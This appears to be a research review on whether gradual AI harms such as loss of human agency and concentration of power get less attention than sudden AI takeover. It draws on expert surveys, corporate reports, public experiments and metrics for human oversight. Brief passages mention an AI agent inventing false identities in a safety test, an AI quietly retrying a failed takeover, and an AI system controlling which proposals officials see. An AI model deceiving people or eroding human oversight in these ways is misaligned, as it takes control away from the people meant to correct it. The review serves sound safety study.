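| AI acting against human goals (misalignment) | About 17% | 9% |
| Developers or states racing one another | 16.6% | 7% |

Concentration of power came close to the two highest-rated risks. The experts gave it an 18% probability of catastrophe, with a confidence interval of 12% to 25%. The interval for dangerous capabilities was 17% to 26%, so the difference between the two may be due to chance. Their average severity ratings were even closer, at 3.47 and 3.49 out of 5. The experts also rated false information among the five most severe risks, but gave it a lower probability of catastrophe, 12.8%.

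Assuming pragmatic measures are taken, the experts gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe. They gave misalignment, the risk behind most takeover stories, a slightly lower chance, so they evidently didn't dismiss risks for being slow.

One participant argued that concentration of power is especially persistent because the companies that develop AI are also the best placed to benefit from it. The averages only weakly support this view. Pragmatic measures reduced the estimate for concentration of power by about 39%, compared with 44% for dangerous capabilities and 43% for weapons and cyberattacks.

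These percentages are hard to compare, however, because very different outcomes count as catastrophes. One participant pointed out that if a million programmers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, their lost pay would reach the $100 billion threshold. Society as a whole could still be flourishing. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would also count as a catastrophe, though most people would consider it far worse. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

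The scale also has no obvious place for gradual disempowerment. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, lists ten kinds of harm that the experts could consider, including deaths, property damage, financial loss and invasion of privacy. The closest is harm to democratic norms, which counts as catastrophic when it reaches "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". But Kulveit and colleagues describe people who could keep their elections and legal rights while losing the influence that made those rights useful. An expert would have to decide whether this counts as democratic collapse, a milder violation or no violation.

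Another column of the scale covers the worst form of epistemic degradation, a "global breakdown of truth and trust", but lesser forms are harder to place. One of the mildest levels in that column includes harmful misinformation that affects thousands of people, while the levels between that and the global breakdown describe harassment, incitement to violence and mass radicalisation. An expert who expected a whole society to become slightly worse informed every year would find no close match.

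Saeri and colleagues suspect that the experts could picture the thresholds more easily for security harms than for gradual social change. If so, the ratings may understate diffuse risks for much the same reason that the neglect argument gives. The five-year limit could also lead the ratings to understate these risks. In the hypothetical country whose tax base changed over ten years, people discovered only in the tenth year how little bargaining power they had. An expert who thought that future was likely could still have given a low rating for harm by 2030.

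Some of the experts cited incidents when they commented on slow harms. One gave loss of human agency a 10% chance of causing severe harm and pointed to suicides linked to people's reliance on chatbots. Another, rating overreliance, mentioned lawyers who had submitted court documents containing material that AI had made up. Incidents may have come to mind most easily, but the experts may also have chosen them because the scale measured harm in deaths and dollars, and a suicide or a legal bill is easier to count than a loss of judgement.

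One expert estimated a 10% chance that loss of human agency would lead to catastrophe without new measures and a 5% chance with them, arguing that cheap safeguards rarely address gradual disempowerment. Another predicted that people would neglect the risk over the next five years, even though those years might offer the best chance to avoid the worst outcomes.

The study also asked all 272 experts to choose up to three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their own fields. Overreliance, a mostly diffuse risk, came eighth on this list but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may have been especially salient, or that the experts cared about harms that the severity scale missed.

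The study's participants may have been more worried than experts in general, since some had nominated themselves. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions do. Both effects could inflate all the ratings without changing their order much. The study also measured what experts believe and worry about, not what they work on. Someone who thinks concentration of power is the greatest danger may still work on testing models for hacking skills because that is the available job.

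### What large companies acknowledge

The same team then checked whether companies mention the risks that experts worry about. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random sample of 100 from the next 900. The team searched 539 annual reports and other public documents, most of them collected in early 2026, for statements acknowledging any of the 24 risks. A company only had to say that a risk existed or was relevant, not that it was doing anything about it.

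The table compares the five risks that most often appeared among the experts' top concerns with the share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged them:

| Risk | Experts who chose it as a top concern | Companies that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% | 35% |
| Concentration of power | 23.5% | 0% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 22.1% | 12% |
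| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% | 0% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% | 4% |

The two columns can be compared because experts could choose up to three of the 24 risks and the companies acknowledged an average of 2.9. If both groups had spread their choices evenly, every figure in the table would be about 12%. All five risks are well above that level among experts, but only weapons and cyberattacks are above it among companies.

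Companies rarely acknowledged several other diffuse risks either. Only 6% mentioned overreliance, 4% loss of human agency and 3% inequality and unemployment, even though these companies might replace their own staff with AI. In news coverage, by contrast, socioeconomic harm was one of the two leading categories.

The difference between diffuse and sudden risks does not fully explain the gap. Companies seldom mentioned dangerous capabilities, and only 2% acknowledged misalignment, although both could lead to a very memorable catastrophe. But 25% acknowledged that AI might devalue human creativity, a slow cultural and economic change. False information was acknowledged by 16%, slightly above the average for all risks.

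A company's own exposure explains some of this pattern. In industries that the experts rated extremely vulnerable to the devaluation of creativity, 67% of companies acknowledged the risk, compared with 17% in industries rated moderately vulnerable. Across all the risks, each additional point on the experts' five-point vulnerability scale was associated with an increase of 7.4 percentage points in the share of companies that acknowledged the risk.

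An industry's vulnerability made less difference to how often its companies mentioned the risks closest to gradual disempowerment. In industries that the experts considered extremely vulnerable to loss of human agency, 10% of companies mentioned that risk. None of the companies in the industries most vulnerable to concentration of power mentioned that risk.

Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that companies tend to report risks to their own finances and leave out risks whose harms fall on the public. A cyberattack can cost a bank money this year, but the bank may benefit if AI concentrates wealth and power in large companies, so it has little reason to warn its investors about that trend. On this account, companies could understand a diffuse risk and still not report it.

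The share of companies that acknowledged a risk had little relation to how severe the experts rated it. The rank correlation was −0.16, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). The confidence interval runs from −0.54 to 0.28, so a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible.

Of the largest 100 companies, 32% said nothing about any AI risk, as did an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000. Their silence doesn't show that they neglect diffuse risks in particular, because they didn't mention cyberattacks, fraud or discrimination either. Whether a company mentions a risk in its annual report is also weak evidence of whether it acts on that risk. Of the largest 100 companies, 71 described some measure against AI risks, but they rarely explained which risk it was for.

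Thirteen of the 100 largest companies develop general-purpose AI, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. They acknowledged 8.1 risks on average, far more than the others, but the most and least commonly acknowledged risks were similar. Eleven acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged misalignment. The four companies that mentioned loss of human agency were all in the information industry, which includes software, telecommunications and the media. The sample left out OpenAI and Anthropic because it covered only listed companies, so it may not represent the developers that write most about long-term risks.

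Developers might also leave some diffuse risks out of their safety work because engineers can't fix them by changing a model. In their study of experts, Saeri and colleagues argue that concentration of power arises largely from the structure of markets, and that competition policy and labour protections are better suited to addressing it than a developer's safety team. Such a team can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack and then restrict it, but it can't learn from testing a single model whether four companies provide most of a country's tax revenue.

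The experts considered users and the general public the most vulnerable, and assigned high responsibility for nearly all the risks to both developers and governments. Their answers don't support a division of labour in which developers deal with their models and governments with the rest. Concentration of power would be neglected if each side left it to the other.

### Public concern

Warnings about human extinction could also distract people from slower harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, reported in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much various AI risks concerned them.

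Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This suggests that the public can worry about both kinds of harm.

The result is evidence against a simple version of the neglect argument, in which every vivid takeover story reduces concern about other AI risks. It doesn't fully test the claim about diffuse risks, because an immediate harm can be sudden or slow. Biased decisions and false news stories already produce recognisable cases, while the loss of human influence mostly lies in the future and produces none. Someone can be very worried about a biased hiring system without having thought about what happens when governments no longer need workers.

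Concern is also easier to increase than effort, because people can worry about one more risk without worrying less about others, while newspapers have limited space and funders have limited budgets. An editor who puts a story about AI takeover on the front page has to move another story further back, even if readers would have been interested in both.

### Which diffuse risks are neglected

If the attention misuse receives is taken as enough, loss of human agency is arguably the most neglected risk. Even after a generous correction for the classifier's errors, the whole category that includes it appeared in less than half as many news articles as misuse did. Only 4% of the largest companies acknowledged loss of human agency, compared with 35% for weapons and cyberattacks. Misuse may deserve more attention because it is already happening, but these counts don't measure how much attention a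 risk deserves.

Expert concern is an imperfect standard, but a better one, because it at least reflects someone's judgement of the danger. By this standard, companies neglect the concentration of power and the loss of shared facts, which more than a fifth of experts chose as top concerns and none of the largest 100 companies mentioned. Companies also neglect dangerous capabilities, so sudden risks can be neglected too. It is unclear whether journalists neglect the concentration of power, because it shares a category with unemployment and energy use.

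Unemployment is a diffuse risk that people do talk about. The news category that includes it was among the most covered, and experts took it seriously. Companies seldom mentioned it, but they have an obvious reason not to publicize the jobs they might cut.

The experts are harder to accuse of neglect, because they rated the concentration of power almost as highly as weapons and cyberattacks, even though the scale probably favoured those two. But Kulveit and colleagues complained about where the work on existential risk goes, and none of these studies counts research projects, staff or grants, so experts may recognise diffuse risks and still do little work on them.

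## Whether availability is the cause and whether more attention is deserved

Experts who already rate a diffuse risk as severe don't need a memorable case to take it seriously, so if they still work on other things, the lack of one is unlikely to be the reason. Even where a lack of memorable cases does explain the neglect, diffuse risks may deserve less attention than sudden ones, because slow harms leave people time to correct them.

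### Fiction and test results

Nobody remembers an AI takeover either, so availability must work through substitutes for memory, such as films, novels and safety test results. Some test results are now quite vivid, such as the false identities an AI agent invented in AISI's exercise.

But test results can't explain how the interest in takeover began. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, probably the best-known book on the subject, in 2014, when no AI system could have attempted a takeover. Fiction is the remaining explanation, but it also depicts slow decline. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone underground while a worldwide machine supplies their food, music and conversation. When it begins to fail, they complain about the faults at first, then get used to them, and nobody understands the whole machine well enough to repair it. The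 Pixar film *WALL-E* (2008) brought a similar idea to a huge audience. Its spaceship passengers ride in floating chairs while machines do all the work, and the captain barely knows how to run the ship.

Someone who favours the availability explanation could answer that people mostly remember how these stories end. Forster's machine stops and the people who depend on it die, and the captain in *WALL-E* has to fight the autopilot for control. Stories about murderous machines are probably also more common than stories like these. This answer is plausible but hard to test, because people who already worry about AI may choose to watch such films.

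Public opinion only partly fits the availability explanation. In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 people in the United States how much each of 16 possible problems with AI concerned them. According to Travis M.'s *Study Report*, misinformation ranked first and scams second, and both regularly produce cases that people hear about. But concentration of power ranked fifth and handing more and more control to AI seventh, while superintelligence ranked only thirteenth. The middle ranks are too close together for their exact order to mean much, but the survey gives no evidence that the public worries more about a takeover than about a slow loss of control.

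Campaign groups found something similar when they tested messages on 1,063 people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests this is because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect extinction with their own lives. If takeover stories do draw attention away from diffuse risks, they probably do so more among researchers and funders than among the public.

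### Other explanations for the neglect

At least five other explanations could account for the same neglect. They differ in what should make people pay more attention to a diffuse risk:

| Explanation | What should raise attention if it is right |
|---|---|
| People have no case to remember | One good example, even if it reveals nothing new about the odds |
| Nobody is to blame | A named person or company that caused the harm knowingly |
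| Nobody can measure the harm | A yearly official figure, even without any examples |
| The subject falls between academic fields | A funder or department that takes responsibility for it |
| Forecasts stop too early | A question about harm by 2050 instead of 2030 |
| Nothing seems likely to help | A remedy that looks workable |

Blame can't be essential for news coverage, since American television networks covered earthquakes far more often than droughts, though neither usually has a culprit. Blame might still matter for AI, because people may find a machine with intentions more alarming than a change in the labour market. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* by having 718 people read neutral articles about AI, in versions that either did or did not describe the software as thinking and deciding. The wording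 made little or no difference to people's views, including on whether humans could lose control. But the articles contained no villain, so the result doesn't show how people respond to a story that has one.

Good measurement doesn't guarantee coverage either. Heart disease is well measured but gets a small share of the news. Officials may respond to figures more than editors do, as they seem to have done with droughts.

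Divisions between fields could make the neglect look worse than it is. 80,000 Hours recommends backgrounds in history, economics, sociology and political science, among others, for work on gradual disempowerment. People in those fields may already be studying parts of it under other names. An economist who measures how much of national income goes to wages is working on the problem, but a count of papers about AI risk would miss that work.

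Short horizons are the easiest of these explanations to check. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about harm by 2030, and could ask a similar group about 2050. If the experts then rated concentration of power well above cyberattacks, the date in the question would explain part of the apparent neglect.

Doubt about remedies is the explanation that best fits experts who rate a diffuse risk highly but work on something else. 80,000 Hours calls gradual disempowerment potentially very important but, like Kulveit and colleagues, has no clear plan for addressing it.

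Some evidence from climate change suggests that vividness alone may not be enough. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), researchers showed such letters to some of 1,654 American parents. The letters increased the parents' empathy but not their donations or support for climate policies. The experiment doesn't show why. The parents may have doubted that their help would matter, or found the letters moving but unconvincing.

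### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To test availability on its own, researchers would have to add an example and change nothing else. For example, four groups could read about an AI system that wrongly denies a benefit to 10,000 people. Two groups read that this happened over one weekend after a faulty update, and the other two that it happened over ten years as officials checked fewer and fewer decisions. In each pair, one group also reads about a woman who lost her flat, while the other reads an equally long description of the office. The number of victims, the responsible agency and the proposed remedy are the same for all four groups.

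Participants then rate their concern from 0 to 100 and divide some real money among charities, which measures effort as well as worry. These are invented results for concern:

| | One weekend | Ten years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the example | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| With the example | 64 | 58 | 6 |

Here people were 20 points less concerned about the slow harm, and the example removes 14 of those points, so the lack of an example would explain most of the gap. If the example had instead raised both ratings by ten points, the gap would still be 20, and examples would increase concern without explaining why slow harms get less of it. Researchers could test blame, figures, horizons and remedies the same way, varying one at a time. To study divisions between fields, they would need other evidence, such as grant records.

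The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of *d* standard deviations in the gap, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 31 / *d*²

people. That is about 350 people per group if *d* is 0.3 and about 3,100 if it is 0.1.

No one appears to have published such an experiment. The closest is *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a study led by Tabi Ward in which 1,794 people in three countries read a short story about an AI risk. Some stories followed one victim and others gave statistics. All raised concern, and those about one victim raised it slightly more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story was an invented one about a nerve agent designed with AI, which suggests that fiction can stand in for memory. But the study compared stories about a victim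 with statistics rather than with no example. Its topics included biased facial recognition, deepfakes and harmful chatbots, and none was a gradual loss of influence.

Clearer Thinking's survey also included an experiment. About half of the participants saw only a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the rest read a longer description with examples as well. Average concern was 0.14 points higher among those who read the descriptions, on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could easily be chance. Travis M. takes this as evidence that vivid detail does little. But the descriptions mixed examples with general arguments, and a survey of 403 people could miss an effect as small as the one Ward found.

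Another pair of experiments happens to compare a slow harm with a sudden one. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write with an AI system about their own lives in a future where a policy problem had arrived. In one experiment, cuts to medical training meant a 14-month wait for a specialist. In the other, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted everyday life. Compared with reading a ready-made story on the same subject, writing made both problems feel closer, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. But it moved policy views by only 0.16 standard deviations on science funding, compared with 0.54 on satellites.

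A slow harm may be harder to turn into political support even when it feels close, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show this. Science funding is a more divisive subject, and the researchers changed their questions between the experiments. The ready-made story about science funding was also unlike the one about satellites. It was about a girl whose cancer was cured, and its writers designed it to win support.

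Better evidence that people overlook diffuse harms because they haven't pictured them comes from *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025). Participants listed possible harms, which the researchers sorted into 17 kinds. Without a story, three kinds (worse health, loss of services and loss of privacy) made up 79% of the answers. The researchers measured the spread of answers by their entropy,

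*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of answers in each kind. Raising 2 to the power *H* gives the number of equally common kinds that would produce the same spread. This was 5 without a story, 7.6 for people who read one and 13 for people who also discussed it. Only the discussion group mentioned political and civic harms. The extra conversation could have helped as much as the story did, and naming a harm is a long way from thinking it likely.

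People can change their minds about sudden risks in a single sitting. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% among 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard. Hou and colleagues gave 97 people articles that warned of catastrophe, and the readers' views also shifted substantially. Both groups received arguments and expert opinions along with any examples, so neither result shows which of these persuaded them. Availability remains a reasonable partial explanation for the neglect of diffuse risks, but nobody has shown that it is the main one.

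### Time to correct course

Whatever the cause of the neglect, it may do little damage if people can still act later. A slow loss of influence gives a society years in which to vote, strike, sue or pass laws, whereas an attack can be over before anyone responds.

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences develops this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, which examines the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that both scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, people are onlookers who slide towards catastrophe without much opposition, whereas people in real societies interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on AI. Jedlička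 adds that many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may organise better than the machine-breakers did.

He also expects countries to adopt AI differently. The European Union has strong traditions of labour protection, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of the economy, so neither is likely to adopt AI as the United States does. His "social singularity" is the point at which people's expectations of advanced AI provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect the technology. Predicting disempowerment could therefore help prevent it.

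British history offers him some support, because the monarchy in Duvenaud's comparison didn't lose its power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649 after a civil war, and James II fled the country in 1688. If people resist as fiercely as those kings did, gradual disempowerment will produce many memorable events, perhaps while people can still reverse it.

Resistance can fail, though. Both kings lost, and so did the textile workers after the government sent soldiers against them. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect security forces equipped with AI to contain revolt. The textile workers at least lived in a country that continued to need workers, unlike the strikers in the hypothetical country.

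Future correction is also a questionable reason to give these risks less attention now, because correction itself requires attention. Somebody has to notice the trend, explain it and organise a response. A town with a good fire brigade has fewer disastrous fires, but it would be a mistake to stop funding the brigade for that reason.

### Warnings from AI and gains in agency

AI might notice many of the problems that people would otherwise miss. One objection to working on gradual disempowerment that 80,000 Hours lists is that if humanity avoids the other dangers, advanced AI systems will help it deal with this one by default. In the hypothetical country, the finance minister could ask an AI adviser in the sixth year how the new power lines would affect voters' influence, and get an honest answer.

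Tom Davidson makes a related point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps dozens of people control them. If their AI systems do what they want, he sees little reason for these people to compete so hard, or let culture drift so far, that they lose power themselves. He accepts that a small group of owners, executives and officials could end up with most of the power.

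That concession matters a great deal to everyone outside the group, because a citizen who has lost all influence over the government gains nothing when forty other people still have some. A warning may not be enough even for the people in charge, since the finance minister could understand the danger perfectly and still face a company that threatens to leave. Better advice might help countries agree on a common tax rate, but it would also help each of them bargain harder for an exception, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

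Many people who use AI say it has given them more control over their lives, which seems to contradict the idea of disempowerment. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025, using diaries, interviews and observation at home and at work. Participants often felt better able to finish tasks, think clearly, handle their emotions and deal with other people. One woman in Singapore credited AI with speeding up her career and raising her pay. People with unstable lives and little support tended to report the largest gains.

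Participants reported fewer gains in what the researchers call structural agency, the ability to navigate and shape complex systems and institutions. Most of the examples involve navigating these systems rather than shaping them. A parent in Singapore learned enough about autism services to judge whether a clinician was worth the money. This helped the parent, but gave them no more say in how the country runs those services. A German actor felt powerless over what AI would do to society. In the hypothetical country, too, every citizen could have felt more capable each year while their strikes became less effective.

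Beacock and colleagues warn that a feeling of agency may not bring material or lasting ability. Several participants feared that they were becoming dependent or, as one put it, "getting dumb", but didn't plan to change their habits. Serious errors didn't put them off either. A chatbot promised a business owner a presentation for investors and failed to deliver it ten hours before the meeting, but she kept using it. If people keep relying on AI after failures like that, their bad experiences won't do much to correct a slow trend.

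The study covers only people who used chatbots every day, so it leaves out those who tried them and gave up. Four of the nine researchers worked at Google, which makes its own chatbot. Even so, the gains are probably real for many people, and anyone who describes AI only as a loss of control will sound wrong to them.

### How much depends on correction

A simple calculation shows how much the comparison between the two kinds of risk depends on correction. Suppose an AI takeover has a 5% chance of happening, after counting everything people do to prevent it, and nobody can correct it afterwards. A diffuse trend has a 20% chance of starting, and people correct 80% of such trends before lock-in. All these figures are invented. If *s* is the chance that the trend starts and *c* is the chance that people correct it, the remaining risk is

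*s*(1 − *c*) = 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%.

The takeover is then the larger risk. If people correct only 60% of such trends, the remaining diffuse risk is 0.20 × 0.40 = 8%, which is larger than the takeover risk. The two are equal when *c* is 75%. Two people who agree on how likely the trend is to start and how likely a takeover is could therefore still rank the risks in opposite order because one is slightly more optimistic about correction.

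The argument that slow harm leaves time to respond treats *c* as something that grows with the number of years available. With a steady 10% chance of correction each year, people would correct the trend within 15 years in 79% of cases, since 1 − 0.9¹⁵ = 0.79. But the trend may also weaken the institutions that would have to correct it. If the yearly chance shrinks by 8% a year, from 10% to 9.2% to 8.5% and so on, extra time helps much less:

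| Time before lock-in | Corrected, steady chance | Remaining risk | Corrected, shrinking chance | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 79% | 4.1% | 60% | 7.9% |
| 30 years | 96% | 0.8% | 69% | 6.1% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 72% | 5.5% |

If the yearly chance of correcting the trend shrinks, the diffuse risk stays above the takeover's 5% no matter how long people have. If Jedlička is right, that chance might instead grow as more people lose their jobs and organise. If it grew by 8% a year, people would correct the trend within 15 years in 95% of cases, leaving a risk of about 1%. Much of his disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is about whether the chance rises or falls.

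The calculation treats the world as one society. If three large blocs each had a 60% chance of correcting the trend, and their chances were independent, all three would fail only 6.4% of the time (0.4³). But the blocs compete, and one that kept people in charge might lose business to one that didn't, so failure in one bloc would make failure in the others more likely.

It also assumes both outcomes are equally bad. 80,000 Hours notes that some versions of disempowerment could resemble a utopia, with people living happily in a society run by benevolent AI systems. Someone who thought the average diffuse outcome was half as bad as a takeover would count the 8% as 4%.

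The larger risk also does not automatically deserve the next dollar. A project that raised the chance of correction from 60% to 65% would lower the diffuse risk by one percentage point. To do as much good, another project would have to cut the takeover risk from 5% to 4%. A funder has to know what such projects cost, and there are few projects on diffuse risks to compare.

### Evidence about correction

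Nobody has a good estimate of *c*. Many societies have survived disruptive technologies, which seems encouraging, but Jedlička himself warns of survivorship bias, since the people who look back on past troubles all live in societies that got through them. He also notes that people recognised some dangers, such as the effect of fossil fuels on the climate, only once they depended heavily on the technology. A fair estimate would start from a list of slow trends drawn up before anyone knew how they would end, and count the ones that people managed to reverse.

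Much of today's AI use still looks easy to correct. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) cites interviews and a survey with people who build AI agents for companies. Of the agents in use that the researchers could measure, 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Companies limit agents this way because the agents are unreliable. A system that does a task correctly 80% of the time has only a 41% chance of getting it right four times in a row (0.8⁴).

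Skorburg argues that this unreliability protects people from a takeover, which would require a long series of successes, but makes slow harm more likely. To get reliable results, companies will rebuild human work around what AI does well, and will then find it hard to go back. He thinks handovers that people can't easily reverse are the most plausible existential risk from AI.

His reassurance about takeover depends on people noticing failures. An AI system that could fail unseen and try again would need only one success, and with an 80% chance per attempt, it would have a 99.8% chance of succeeding within four tries. Models are also improving quickly, and Skorburg doesn't expect the gap in reliability to last. If reviewers gradually stop checking, that loss of oversight could also make a sudden disaster more likely, and the two risks in the calculation would no longer be separate.

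How easily people can go back to working without AI probably varies a lot by use. When researchers took AI away from Norwegian doctors, the doctors found polyps about as often as they had before they first used it. A benefits office that had dismissed its caseworkers would have to recruit and train new ones, and by then it might have nobody left who could teach them the job.

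## Measures that make slow change visible

When some caseworkers at a benefits office forget how to assess a claim, the office can retrain them only if someone notices while others still remember. An indicator, a quantity measured repeatedly, could reveal such a decline before it causes an incident.

A useful indicator must track the harm itself, not just something that usually goes with it. For example, a count of completed code reviews would have hidden the decline in oversight at the software company in He and colleagues' study.

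An indicator also needs a fixed baseline, because people's sense of what is normal shifts within a few years. If an agency's reviewers catch 2% fewer errors each year than the year before, every annual report will look much like the last, yet after 20 years the reviewers will catch a third fewer errors. And an indicator must be able to show improvement. A running total of AI incidents can only go up, so it can't show whether a new safeguard has worked.

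### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, RAND researchers Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose indicators for the loss of people's ability to make decisions together. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question regardless of what everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how many members the minimal ones have, and how many of those members are human.

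Take a committee of five officials that decides by majority. Any three of them form a minimal decisive coalition, and there are ten ways to choose three people out of five. The ministry then replaces the officials with AI systems, one at a time:

| AI systems on the committee | Minimal coalitions with only humans | Mixed | With only AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
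| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

After two replacements, the three remaining human officials can still decide alone if they all agree. After the third, the AI systems can do so instead. Each replacement lowered the human share of seats by 20 percentage points, but only the third transferred the power to decide. The minimal coalitions have three members throughout, so a monitor who tracked only their size would have missed the transfer.

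In the example, humans lose seats and AI systems gain them. Moon and Boudreaux call these changes disenfranchisement and AI enfranchisement, two of the pathways by which they say AI can erode human agency. If the ministry abolished the seats instead of filling them with AI, the minimal coalition would shrink from three people to one, so the measure to track would be the coalition's size.

The remaining pathway is agenda control. If all five officials keep their votes but an AI system chooses which four of 20 proposals they see, they cannot adopt the other 16 and may never hear about them. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this pathway the most subtle of the three and practically invisible. A count of seats would still show ten all-human coalitions. To detect the problem, an auditor would have to show the officials some of the rejected proposals and ask whether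 they would have preferred any of them.

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux offer this state as a reference point for judging how far the erosion has gone. Taken literally, the definition fits a human dictator but not five AI systems that vote by majority, since they form ten minimal coalitions. Anyone applying it therefore also needs to consider the number of humans in the coalitions.

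Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as military decisions and critical infrastructure. The effect of such a rule would depend heavily on its details. For example, if a committee of three AIs and two humans needed four votes to act, every decisive coalition would include a human. The two humans together could block a decision, but they couldn't make one without AI votes.

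Counting coalitions works best where people have formal votes, and it can miss a loss of influence that doesn't change those votes. In the hypothetical country whose tax base changed over ten years, the voters, ministers and committee members were human throughout. Their coalitions would have looked the same in the tenth year as in the first, so the share of tax revenue from wages would have been a better indicator.

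### Why adoption figures are not enough

Most decisions in a ministry or a company don't involve a vote. For these, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the system handles. Organisations could record all of this fairly cheaply.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online essay, objects that many proposed measures don't distinguish between uses of AI that empower people and those that disempower them. If all programmers have AI write their code, they may have lost control of their software, or they may be building things they could never have built before. Boudreaux himself says that AI has increased his agency in many ways, because he can now make apps and simulations. Kulveit and colleagues also recognised the problem. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must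 Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), their first research priority is to distinguish beneficial support for human abilities from harmful displacement of human influence.

Even the override rate is ambiguous. Suppose an AI system makes mistakes in 10% of cases and its human supervisors catch 80% of them, so they override it in 8% of cases. Five years later, they override it in only 1.6% of cases. The system may now make mistakes in only 2% of cases, with the supervisors still catching 80% of them. Or it may still make mistakes in 10% of cases, with the supervisors now catching only 16%. The override log would not show whether the system had improved or supervision had become alarmingly weak.

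The essay suggests several ways to tell such cases apart. Researchers could interview people who use AI in a particular job, or ask them whether they feel disempowered. Self-reports can mislead, though, since the chatbot users in Beacock and colleagues' study often felt more capable without gaining any say in how institutions work. Researchers could also look at what people do with AI, as *Who's in Charge?* did by examining conversations. That study looked only at individuals because their situations were easier to investigate than society's.

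Researchers could also test whether people can predict what a system will do. The essay contrasts an artist who realises a particular vision with someone who types prompts and picks the best of the pictures. One reader added the example of a piano, which lets people make music they could never produce with their voices but still responds predictably to each key. In a benefits office, researchers could give caseworkers 50 claims each year and ask them to predict the AI system's decisions. If their predictions kept getting worse, they would be losing their understanding of the system even if its decisions were getting better. The test wouldn't measure control, because a caseworker might predict every decision correctly and have no power to change any of them.

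### Planting errors for people to catch

The essay's most direct suggestion is to test human overseers by sending them cases they ought to flag. This would resolve the ambiguity in the override rate, because the tester would know how many mistakes there were to catch.

In a test of this kind in *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

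False alarms matter because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. A standard measure that takes them into account is

*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of correct items flagged),

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For the experts in *EduPanel* this gives −0.15 − (−1.28), or about 1.13. A team that caught 60% of errors but also flagged 30% of correct items would score only 0.78. It would catch more errors, but it would be worse at telling errors from correct work.

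Testers also need to switch the AI off. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, simulated organisations that use an automated checker and decide how much practice to pay for so that their staff can check without it. Each organisation minimises its total cost, including the full harm from missed errors. These are the shares of errors that they detect at a 5% false-alarm rate:

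| Automated checker | While it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

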